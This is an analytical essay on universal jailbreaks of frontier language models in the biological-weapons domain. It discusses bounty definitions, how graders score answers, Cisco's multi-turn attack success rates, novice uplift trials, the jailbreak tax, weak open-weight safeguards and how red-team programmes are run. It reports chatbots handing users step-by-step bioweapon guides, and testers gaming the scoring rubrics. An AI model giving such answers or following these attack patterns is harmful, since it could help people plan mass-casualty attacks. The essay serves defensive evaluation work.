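| Timm and colleagues | Universal | No | No | No |
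| OpenAI, bounties | No | Unclear | No | No, though it could have won a smaller prize in 2025 |

Everyone agrees that a jailbreak that gets one full answer is narrow. The important disagreement is over a jailbreak that gets nine out of ten. Nine answers would be almost as useful as ten to someone planning to misuse the model, unless the missing one was indispensable. Yet if the definition requires all ten, the developer could truthfully announce that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. A stricter definition therefore makes the attacker's task harder and the developer's record look better. Anthropic's high-risk category partly corrects for this by naming and counting near misses.

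OpenAI's public rules require a prompt that will "successfully answer" the questions but don't specify how much detail that takes, so it is unclear whether vague answers count. The company's graders presumably have a standard, but outsiders can't tell whether it is closer to half the detail an unguarded model would give or all of it. They therefore can't easily compare a failed OpenAI bounty with a failed Anthropic one.

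OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty offered more for a reusable prompt, with $25,000 for the first prompt to clear all ten questions and $10,000 for the first team to clear them with several prompts. The April 2026 rules list no separate prize for clearing all ten with several prompts, only smaller discretionary awards for partial wins. In 2025, Anthropic added up each tester's best answers across all their reports, reasoning that people can combine jailbreaks in practice. This is a useful extra measure because a patient attacker with ten unrelated jailbreaks can still get all ten answers.

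Requiring a jailbreak to work on every question suits a bounty because the organiser and the tester can agree on who has won. A fixed share of a large set works better for comparing models, since one odd question has little effect on the result. A developer deciding what to repair needs a lower bar, such as six questions out of eight, because waiting for a perfect score would leave serious weaknesses unfixed. The UK AI Security Institute's definition comes closest to testing whether the safeguards still make any practical difference, which is what a government wants to know. But "a range" of requests leaves a lot to the Institute's judgement, and readers can't check that judgement against a number.

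### How graders decide that an answer counts

All these definitions depend on someone deciding whether each answer is a success, and the model's tone is a poor guide. Timm and colleagues told human labellers to judge the substance of the whole response. An answer that gave usable instructions counted as a success even if it opened with an apology, while an eager opening with nothing harmful after it counted as a failure. Labellers also rejected harmful answers to a different question and cases where the jailbreak had distorted the original request.

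Tests at this scale usually rely on a rubric, a checklist of what a harmful answer would contain. In 2025 Anthropic built its rubrics by asking a model without refusal training each target question and listing the key information its answers had in common. A language model then scored each tester's answer against the list. Anthropic paid for any answer that scored at least half the average for the model without refusal training.

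Suppose a rubric has 20 points and the unguarded model scores 14 on average. A tester's answer then needs at least 7 points, half that average. Comparing the answer with the unguarded model's score, rather than with a perfect 20, separates what the safeguards withheld from what the model didn't know.

Outside testers often have no unguarded version of the model to compare with. Timm and colleagues wrote their rubrics from ten answers that a jailbroken open-weight model gave to each question. The rubrics are therefore based on a different model's knowledge, and a good answer that used another approach might lose points.

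A rubric also measures coverage rather than usefulness. An answer that earns half the points may provide much less than half the help if it omits an essential step. Most of the highest-scoring reports from Anthropic's testers in 2025 did well by exploiting the grading, not by getting past the defences. Some drew out very long answers that gained points through volume, and others changed the question until it was barely the forbidden one. When Anthropic ran a sample of the testers' prompts on a model with no safety training, only about 16 per cent produced an answer that passed. Since safeguards couldn't have caused those failures, the most likely explanation is that many prompts no longer asked for the information the rubric covered.

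Later grading methods included checks against this. For its automated test on chemical weapons, Anthropic required a grader to confirm that the answer addressed the original harmful question. It also lowered the required coverage to a quarter of the topics in an unguarded answer, including at least two harmful ones, so attack success rates from that test aren't comparable with those from the human test in the same paper.

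Timm and colleagues use three automated graders, each of which scores an answer from 0 to 1. The first scores how fully the answer complies, and the second scores how relevant it is. The third scores how much of the rubric's harmful content the answer contains, ignoring harmless background. An answer succeeds only if it scores at least 0.75 on each of the first two and at least 0.5 on the third.

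To check the automated verdicts, red team members labelled 600 attempts by hand. After a second look at disagreements, the automated and human verdicts matched in 89 per cent of cases. The automated grading marked a failure as a success only 2.3 per cent of the time, but it missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes. In biology it missed 21 out of 61, or about a third.

That is a large error for a rule with a 75 per cent threshold. If the misses were spread evenly, a biological jailbreak that truly answered all 72 requests would score about 47, short of the 54 it needs. The misses evidently aren't spread evenly, because the same graders passed some biological jailbreaks on one older model. The error rate is also only a rough estimate, since it comes from 61 examples. Still, the grading probably leads Timm and colleagues to undercount universal jailbreaks in biology. The problem is much smaller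 for cyberattacks, where the graders missed about 11 per cent.

None of this shows that the science in an answer is correct. The labellers were experts in attacking models, not in biology. For technical questions, they only had to decide whether an answer was specific enough for a specialist to check. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed neither accuracy nor uplift. The UK AI Security Institute similarly warns that its own measurements of how often models comply don't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

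Checking accuracy takes subject experts, and there are too few of them to read thousands of answers. Confirming that an answer to a dangerous question is correct also makes that answer more dangerous. Anthropic avoided part of this problem in 2025 by choosing target questions whose answers would not be hazardous to spread. That made it safer to give the questions to outsiders, but it also meant that the test measured success on substitutes for the most dangerous requests. A sensible compromise is to have automated graders sort most of the answers and ask experts about the few that determine the verdict.

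### Did Cisco find a universal jailbreak?

In July 2026, news reports described what sounded like a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, a Next Web article relaying Wall Street Journal reporting, reported that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. The headline added that attack success rates had reached 88 per cent. Readers could take this to mean that one method had extracted 88 per cent of the biological answers it sought.

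The percentage comes from an earlier and much broader Cisco study, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), published in May. The study tested 15 models with 6,986 attacks across 1,456 conversations. The attack success rate ranged from 7.89 per cent for one of Amazon's models to 88.30 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off. With reasoning turned on, Grok's rate fell to 43.47 per cent.

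These attacks covered many kinds of content, and Conley and Chang give no separate rate for biological weapons. The overall average is little help in estimating one because the success rate varied widely by category. Across the 15 models, it was 3.70 per cent for bomb threats and 61.33 per cent for content about murder. Most categories had only five attacks per model, so in those categories the outcome of one attack changes a model's rate by 20 percentage points.

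Even a high rate for biology wouldn't have shown universality, because the study counts successful attacks, not how many requests each attack unlocks. If 100 attacks are each tailored to their own request and 88 succeed, the attack success rate is 88 per cent, yet there may be no universal jailbreak among them. Conversely, one universal jailbreak among 99 useless attempts would hardly affect the rate.

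The May study also doesn't establish whether the attacks met the other conditions. It records each attempt as a success or a failure, without comparing the answer's level of detail with that of an unguarded model's answer. The attacker could adapt at every turn rather than reuse one fixed approach. Conley and Chang state that they measured the underlying models, without the content filters and other controls that a finished product may add.

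The biological conversations reported in July are separate, weaker evidence. The Next Web names three chatbots and gives a number of turns, but doesn't say how many different requests the researchers made, how complete the answers were, or whether the same approach worked on all three chatbots. The experts it mentions who found some answers "dangerously accurate" were reading real users' conversations with ChatGPT, not Cisco's conversations. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates the Wall Street Journal's investigation of those users to 25 July.

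Cisco found that 2.74 per cent of single prompts succeeded against GPT-5.4, compared with 24.68 per cent of attacks in longer conversations, so a test that allows only one prompt can badly understate what a persistent user can achieve. Amazon's models did better in conversation, which suggests that neither kind of test can replace the other. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, concluded that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user. That could be true even if nobody found another universal jailbreak, because a persistent user can work out a new attack for each question. The public evidence shows that three leading chatbots had at least narrow weaknesses in biology. Cisco's researchers may also have had a reusable method that worked across the domain, but nothing they or the newspapers published establishes that.

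## Why a universal jailbreak is treated as a serious failure

Developers treat a universal jailbreak as worse than a collection of narrow ones, even though a persistent user may not need a universal one. They reason that a weapons project needs many answers, and that a universal jailbreak takes effort to find once but then works repeatedly and can be passed to people who could not have found it themselves. They also assume that the jailbreak doesn't degrade the model's answers, that those answers make a real difference to what these people can do, and that the harm that might follow is very large.

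The premises depend on one another. If the answers were useless, it wouldn't matter how cheaply people could get them. The premises about cost and sharing rest mostly on arithmetic, while those about usefulness rest on experiments with conflicting results.

### Thirty questions and one method

OpenAI's view that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of questions is a judgement, but one experiment gives an idea of how much beginners ask. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people with very little laboratory experience access to leading models during eight weeks of practical work. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 850 each over about 37 sessions, for tasks well short of making a weapon.

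Many of the questions in a weapons project would be ordinary ones that no safeguard blocks. Suppose that safeguards would block 30 of them, and that getting past the safeguards for a single question takes 20 hours of trial and error. A universal jailbreak takes 200 hours to find, after which each question takes half an hour. These figures are invented, but they show where the savings come from:

| Project | Separate bypasses | Universal jailbreak |
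|---|---|---|
| First project, 30 blocked questions | 600 hours | 215 hours |
| The same person's next project, 30 new questions | 600 hours | 15 hours |
| Someone else's project, 30 new questions, starting from what the first person found | 600 hours | 15 hours |

The universal jailbreak saves about two thirds of the work on the first project and nearly all of it on later ones. An attacker recovers the effort of finding it at the eleventh question. Someone who wanted only five answers would do less work by finding five separate bypasses, so the argument depends on the premise that the attacker needs many answers. For a crime that depended on one secret fact, a narrow jailbreak would be as bad as a universal one.

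Another layer of safeguards may not add much to the 200 hours needed to find a universal jailbreak if it shares a weakness with the existing layers. But searching attracts attention. If every 20 hours of searching carried a 5 per cent risk of a ban, someone looking for 30 separate bypasses would have a 79 per cent chance of losing the account, compared with 40 per cent for someone looking for a universal jailbreak. The actual gap would be smaller, because reviewers can also notice the questions asked after a successful search.

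Sharing jailbreaks matters because few people have all the abilities an attack requires. People seldom have both skill at breaking models and knowledge of biology, as OpenAI found with its testers, and presumably very few people with either want to hurt anyone. But a hobbyist might find a reusable jailbreak and post it to impress other hobbyists, and a stranger could then misuse it.

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that a jailbreak already circulating publicly for one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek worked unchanged on that model's successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

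When a developer hosts the model, the developer can see a publicly posted jailbreak and fix the weakness. A widely known jailbreak may not last long, while a small group that keeps one private could use it for much longer. The premise about sharing is therefore strongest for open-weight models, where nobody can fix the copies, and for groups whose members trust each other.

### What novices gain on paper

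Uplift compares what a person can do with a model to a baseline, usually what the same person could do using the internet. Anthropic argues that a capable model, unlike a website, can pick out reliable information from a mass of contradictory material and help immediately when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong.

The first experiments found little evidence that language models help people prepare biological attacks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes an OpenAI experiment with 100 participants. GPT-4 made their answers about creating biological threats at most slightly more accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without a language model. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old.

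The UK AI Security Institute found a much larger effect with later models. It asked people without relevant expertise to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a virology procedure. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The Institute grades protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. It has checked some of them in a laboratory.

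The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, were 4.7 times as high with a model. This is not the same as 4.7 times as many people succeeding. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, the success rate with a model would be about 54 per cent, with a confidence interval of 41 to 66 per cent. If only 2 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, the rate with a model would be about 9 per cent. The practical importance of the result therefore depends a good deal on how many people could succeed without a model.

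In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of computer-based work. They recruited 57 biology novices, 47 of whom had scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience. The participants worked on eight sets of problems, from multiple-choice questions to design tasks that allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues also had scores on four of the sets from experts who were not allowed to use models, and the novices with models did better than the experts on three of them.

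There were few participants, and they knew which group they were in, so the exact multiple is somewhat uncertain, but an effect this large is unlikely to be an accident. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the best answers the models could give. Novices who learned to use the models better would presumably gain more.

### What they gain at the bench

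None of this involved laboratory work. One objection to the argument is that physical work is the real obstacle, and that a model can't do it or teach it through text. Researchers call the relevant skill tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

Hong and colleagues tested the objection in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups. One could use only the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Each group had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that stand in for parts of making a virus, with no instruction except safety training and a short course on using language models. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

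Because the models ran without safety classifiers, the trial roughly measures how much a universal jailbreak would have helped a beginner at the time, at least with questions about practical technique.

Models helped little on the trial's main measure, completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The group with models had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner.

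So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the model group to complete the sequence. At the actual completion rates, Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After seeing the data, they therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to a language model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a small negative effect or a substantial benefit, but probably not with anything near the fourfold gains on paper.

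People with models did get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group than of the group without models reached 21 of those steps. With more time, people with models might have completed more of the tasks, though the trial can't show that.

Good written advice translated poorly into results. Hong and colleagues suggest that tests of models usually contain questions written by experts, in an expert's vocabulary. A beginner doesn't know what to ask next or when an answer is wrong. Demonstration may also work better than text for some skills, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who exchanged more text with the models were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

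Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) give a less reassuring explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, read the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks, focusing on a task in which participants first chose DNA pieces and a method for joining them. That choice requires no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly, 12 of whom succeeded, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, right and wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their final attempt with materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 per cent, almost twice the rate implied by the first count.

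The models' wrong advice seems to have caused a good part of the failure. But those 29 people may have been more careful than the others, so the others wouldn't necessarily have done as well with correct advice. Still, a model's mistakes are much easier to fix than a beginner's clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly written questions better. They expect a new trial with newer models to find more uplift, which is reasonable but untested.

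Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that have little in common. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, but diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience is weak protection.

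The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard. But learning a single skill is easier than completing a chain of them. If a novice has a 55 per cent chance at each of five independent steps, the chance of completing all five is only 5 per cent. Raising each chance to 70 per cent would raise the total to 17 per cent, so modest help at every step would, in principle, add up. In the trial, though, the estimated gain for the three central tasks was only about 1.3-fold, and the interval again included the possibility of no effect.

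Machines may eventually take over some of the physical work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a written request into a molecular biology experiment and direct the equipment that carries it out. People still built the laboratory, prepared its materials and dealt with some of the breakdowns, and the demonstrations didn't involve living cells. Turner notes that the study doesn't show a novice could do dangerous work this way. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a similar change in the stage before the laboratory, where agents can increasingly run specialised design software that once needed a trained user.

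The difficulty of hands-on work evidently did limit beginners in 2025, so a fourfold gain on written tasks should not be read as a fourfold gain in danger. But this gives developers little reason to relax about universal jailbreaks in later models, because part of what looked like a lack of manual skill was the result of bad advice from older models.

### The jailbreak tax

Jailbreaks probably make answers worse partly because many add long, complicated instructions that the model has to follow while it works on the question. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) credit earlier researchers, including Nikolić and colleagues (2025), with establishing that this drop in quality, called the jailbreak tax, exists. The finding was good news for developers because, if better safeguards forced attackers to use more complicated jailbreaks, even successful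 attackers would get worse scientific answers.

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic published a less comforting result in May 2026. They applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models of different strengths, then gave the models five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red teamers who had attacked real safeguards. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, because an attacker would also look for the wording that worked best.

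The loss in accuracy from a jailbreak is measured as a share of the model's normal accuracy: (A − J) / A, where A is the accuracy without a jailbreak and J the accuracy with one. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 7.7 per cent. At these rates, a weaker model that normally scored 60 out of 100 would drop to about 40, and a stronger one that scored 90 would drop to about 83. Even with a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 did better on every set of questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without one.

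An attacker isn't stuck with the average jailbreak, either. One automated attack reduced the strongest configuration's accuracy by only about 2 per cent.

Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that required more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8 per cent on the question set that required the most reasoning and 12 per cent on the one that required the least. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because they tested only five question sets, which also differed in other ways. In a preliminary experiment, a selection of the jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40 per cent when a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training worked on a longer task with many steps.

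A weapons project resembles that long task more than a multiple-choice test, so the tax may persist where it would help most. But an attacker can retry a failed step, and the tax has been shrinking as models improve. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers of leading models leave it out of their safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. That seems right, because a developer has little control over the tax and could lose its protection with the next model.

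### The size of the harm

The last premise explains why a developer would act on such uncertain evidence of uplift. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineered outbreak would kill a million people, and that widespread access to an unguarded model would raise its yearly chance from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. Expected deaths would rise by 1,000 a year, even though the outbreak would probably not happen in any given year.

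Real estimates of these probabilities come from forecasters because there are hardly any events to count. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey that accompanied the laboratory trial. The forecasters associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's answers.

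Forecasters evidently don't expect a fivefold increase in laboratory skill to increase the danger fivefold, plausibly because beginners with chatbots account for only part of the risk. A doubling of the risk would still be serious if the starting probability were more than negligible. The weakness of this kind of reasoning is that it can justify almost any precaution if the imagined disaster is large enough. Over-blocking also has an expected harm, because it delays vaccines and treatments, and a fair calculation has to include both harms.

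### Attempts that companies have reported

A Wall Street Journal investigation in July 2026 found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons since the previous summer, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't report them to the authorities, and the law did not require it to.

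It is unclear how many of these users needed a jailbreak. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, emphasises that users can get around refusal rules. But The Decoder also relays a claim that executives told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. If so, some of the guides may have come from a model that was too willing to answer. Asking about weapons is also weak evidence of planning to build one, and some users may have been curious or testing the system.

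The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse concern more capable people. The report covers activity Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and it presents the most notable cases, not typical ones. All the biological cases involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more powerful Fable or Mythos models. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one case in which the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus more dangerous. The New York Times dates the request to May and notes that such research can be legitimate and contribute to vaccines.

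These were scientists who had laboratories or the prospect of one, so the original argument about novices doesn't fit them well. Anthropic says its evaluations of two 2025 models, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, showed that they were far from being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Its safeguards at the time therefore focused on keeping novices from recreating known weapons. The company no longer thinks that is enough for its current models. If it is right, a universal jailbreak could now also help sophisticated users, who already have the practical skills. A lack of those skills held back the beginners in the trial.

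### Questions that need no jailbreak

The Anthropic cases also illustrate an objection, which is that a universal jailbreak may add little if so much is available without one. A person can ask for help with what looks like ordinary research, or divide a project into questions that each look harmless, and never trigger a safeguard. Fox Business quotes Anthropic as saying that sophisticated actors exploit the dual-use nature of biology to maintain "plausible deniability". In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

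That percentage is weaker evidence about weapons than it seems, because the participants were answering biology test questions, many of which a safeguard has no reason to block. Safeguards that aim to stop extended help with a weapon, as Anthropic's do, deliberately allow a lot of dual-use science.

Splitting a project into innocent-looking questions takes expertise. The person has to know what to ask and how to put the answers together, without a supervisor to point out what is missing. The beginners in the laboratory trial struggled even when they could ask openly for whatever they wanted. A universal jailbreak would let a beginner state the real goal and ask the model to plan the work, which is the part a beginner is least able to do.

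The objection is much stronger when the user is an expert. A trained scientist can probably get a lot of help by presenting requests as legitimate work, so a universal jailbreak would mostly save that person time. If developers blocked the jailbreak, the scientist could still disguise requests, and developers would have to rely on account review and identity checks to limit this.

### Less guarded models

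An attacker who meets a refusal can also try another model. Fox Business reports that in the grant application case, the researchers had arranged for another AI model to receive the requests Claude refused. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that people who misuse AI may use different models at different points in their work, though this observation is about threats in general.

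In May 2026, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. It refused every direct request, but with any of three fairly simple jailbreaks it answered between 98 and 100 per cent of requests in every domain. The most laborious jailbreak took an attacker about two and a half hours. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming, so the jailbreak tax (the loss of ability that a jailbreak can cause) offered no real protection.

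The model refused every direct request, so anyone who tested it only that way would have been reassured. Struppek and colleagues ran their attacks through DeepSeek's online service. The company could in principle still improve the safeguards on that service, but not on downloaded copies.

The objection is that a universal jailbreak of a carefully guarded model gives an attacker only what a poorly guarded model already offers. It therefore provides no uplift, because uplift is measured against the help already available. A universal jailbreak of a three-year-old model, for example, would embarrass its developer but endanger no one, because an attacker could download a better model for free.

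The strength of the objection depends on how good the alternatives are. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put its overall abilities about eight months behind the leading models. That is the top of the four-to-eight-month range in the UK AI Security Institute's review. Eight months earlier, in August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had just introduced their stronger biological safeguards. By this rough measure, an open-weight model had caught up with the first models those safeguards protected, and universal jailbreaks of those models mattered much less.

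DeepSeek's model could be further behind in biology than in general ability. Models from mid-2025 also gave beginners little measurable help in the laboratory. The models people can now download without effective safeguards may therefore offer roughly the level of assistance for which the evidence of danger is weakest.

### What a delay is worth

The usual answer to the objection about open-weight models is that safeguards on the leading models give society time to prepare. Some writers on AI policy call this period an adaptation buffer. It begins when a dangerous ability first appears in a few well-guarded models and ends when anyone can get the same ability without restrictions. During the buffer, governments and companies can study what the new models make possible and respond, for instance by improving the screening of DNA orders or using the same models to develop treatments.

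Suppose the lag is eight months. If the safeguards hold, society has that long to prepare. If someone finds a universal jailbreak after two months and shares it, that time ends six months early. If the developer fixes the weakness within a month, attackers get a month of access, but the remaining five months are still useful. A narrow jailbreak hardly affects the time available because it releases only one answer. How serious a universal jailbreak is depends on how far ahead the model is and how long the weakness lasts.

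Few governments could pass and enforce a law in eight months, and a new vaccine usually takes longer. But as the leading models improve, the lag gives defenders advance notice of each new level of ability, and the most capable help at any moment stays behind safeguards. This notice is particularly valuable now if Rodriguez and colleagues are right that 2026 models give better laboratory advice. If the lag stays the same, open-weight models would match the models of late 2026 around the middle of 2027.

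The argument for buying time assumes that all the leading models have strong safeguards. They don't, and no single developer can fix that. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much an attacker must spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. It did break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the costs across the four models differed by more than a hundredfold.

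An attacker has little reason to work on a difficult jailbreak if an easier one gives access to a model that is nearly as good at biology. In that case, the length of the time buffer depends on the least protected of the comparable models, and Anthropic or OpenAI could not extend it by improving its own classifiers. Their stronger safeguards delay misuse only of the abilities that their models have and the poorly protected ones lack.

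## How people search: bounties, expert teams and government testers

How long a safeguard delays misuse depends on how hard it is to break, which developers learn mainly by asking people to try. Some run bounties, contests that pay outsiders for working jailbreaks. They also hire specialist firms, assign their own staff and give government institutes early access. Testers have reached different results on the same system, and much of the difference comes from the organiser's choices.

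### Choices that shape the result

An organiser must specify what testers may attack. OpenAI limited its April 2026 bounty to GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, an application for programmers, so a jailbreak that worked only in ChatGPT would not have qualified. A narrow scope makes findings easier to reproduce and repair, but it leaves other ways to access the same model untested, and these may have weaker safeguards.

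Testers also stand in for some kind of attacker, and the result can depend on which kind. OpenAI ran two exercises on ChatGPT agent before its release in July 2025. In one, 16 experienced testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety looked for jailbreaks. In the other, contractors with technical backgrounds outside biology played novice attackers. These novices took two one-hour quizzes about biological threats, one with the agent and one with only search engines and similar resources. On one subject they averaged 50.5 per cent with the agent and 44.7 per cent without it, and on the other 36.9 and 37.8 per cent. OpenAI concluded that the agent had no large effect, but the exercise was too small to detect a modest one.

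Government testers found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of the product, although the novices' scores alone might have suggested that the safeguards were sound. A test with novices measures what beginners can get on their own, but not what they could get with a jailbreak that someone more skilled had found and shared.

Since then, OpenAI has started to prepare for more capable attackers. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company wrote four scenarios in which a future model helps to create novel biological threats, consulted independent experts about them, and shared them with a few trusted outsiders. It then used the scenarios to develop six new tasks for testing its defences. In early results, the safeguards caught 93.5 per cent of the key prompts that testers wrote while attempting the tasks.

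Bounties usually screen their applicants. Anthropic ran its first one with HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes, and invited 405 of 800 applicants based on their available time, experience and ethical judgement. The group ranged from university professors to motivated newcomers. In 2025 OpenAI asked applicants for a brief track record and a 150-word plan, and those it accepted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Screening lowers the risk that a tester will misuse or sell a jailbreak. It presumably also keeps out some talented people who prefer to stay anonymous or won't sign an agreement.

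Accepted testers receive a fixed set of target questions, which organisers usually keep from the public. Publishing the questions would reveal what the developer considers most dangerous and let people tailor attacks in advance. Partway through a series of bounties it reported in January 2026, Anthropic replaced four of its eight questions and gave testers the old ones to practise on, along with the grading checklists. The reports improved, but results from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

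Testers find more weaknesses in the time available when they can see more of the system. An ordinary user whose request is refused learns only that something blocked it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let testers from four private organisations read the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and showed them immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Security specialists call this grey-box access. Because it speeds up testing, the time these testers take is a poor guide to how long an outsider would need.

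Payment rules influence which weaknesses testers look for. In the first bounty, Anthropic paid by the number of questions answered, counting any answer with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. Anthropic acknowledges that testers might have found stronger attacks with more incentive. In later rounds, it raised the reward by 5 per cent for each additional answer with at least three quarters of the unguarded model's detail. It also moved money from narrow attacks to broad ones.

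OpenAI's bounties reserve the main prize for the first person to get the model to answer every question. Partial success may earn only a discretionary award. This rewards universality more directly, but a tester who can get answers to most of the questions has a reason to keep working before reporting the weakness, when the developer would benefit from hearing about it at once.

Testers privately report what they find to the developer, and in a well-run exercise they attack the system again after the developer repairs it. A repair may block the reported prompt but not a slight variation of it, so a retest by the same people is a much better check than the developer's own assurance. The government testers completed four rounds of this with OpenAI before the release of ChatGPT agent.

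### Anthropic's first bounty and its public demonstration

Anthropic's first bounty ran for two months and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions. Anthropic invited 405 people and counted 183 of them as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. They submitted 113 reports. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at half detail, but none contained answers to all ten. Under the stricter standard of full detail, no report contained answers to more than five, and the most successful tester got answers to six across all their reports.

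The figure of more than 3,000 hours is an estimate. Anthropic divided its usage logs into fixed time slots, counted the slots in which each person was active, and adjusted the totals using a survey that paid testers $50 to report their hours. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, or about 26 per active tester, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic warns that people may have overstated their hours. The company paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 an hour at the central estimate. That is low pay for skilled security work, so the most expensive specialists probably did not take part.

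In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week. It had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Four entrants cleared all eight levels, each in the last two days. One, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another entry borderline because its author had to adapt the method to several questions and supply part of one answer. The other two entrants had no method that met the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four entrants a total of $55,000.

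Both exercises took thousands of hours, so the amount of effort doesn't explain why only the second produced a universal jailbreak. A more likely reason is the strictness of the safeguards. The prototype in the first bounty refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic to Claude, and it was hard to jailbreak simply because it refused so much. By the time of the demonstration, Anthropic had developed classifiers that refused far less.

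For most of the first bounty, testers could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. In the demonstration, an automated grader judged answers as people worked, so they could adjust their attempts far more often. Anthropic notes that a real attacker would have no grader and would have to test an answer by following its instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

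The demonstration had two fewer questions, covered only chemistry, and let anyone enter. All these things changed at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. I think strictness and feedback mattered most, but a reader could reasonably weigh the factors differently. The demonstration also gives no direct evidence about biology. Its timing is still a useful warning, because if Anthropic had closed it after five days, it would have reported a second search that found no universal jailbreak.

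### The campaigns behind the 2026 classifiers

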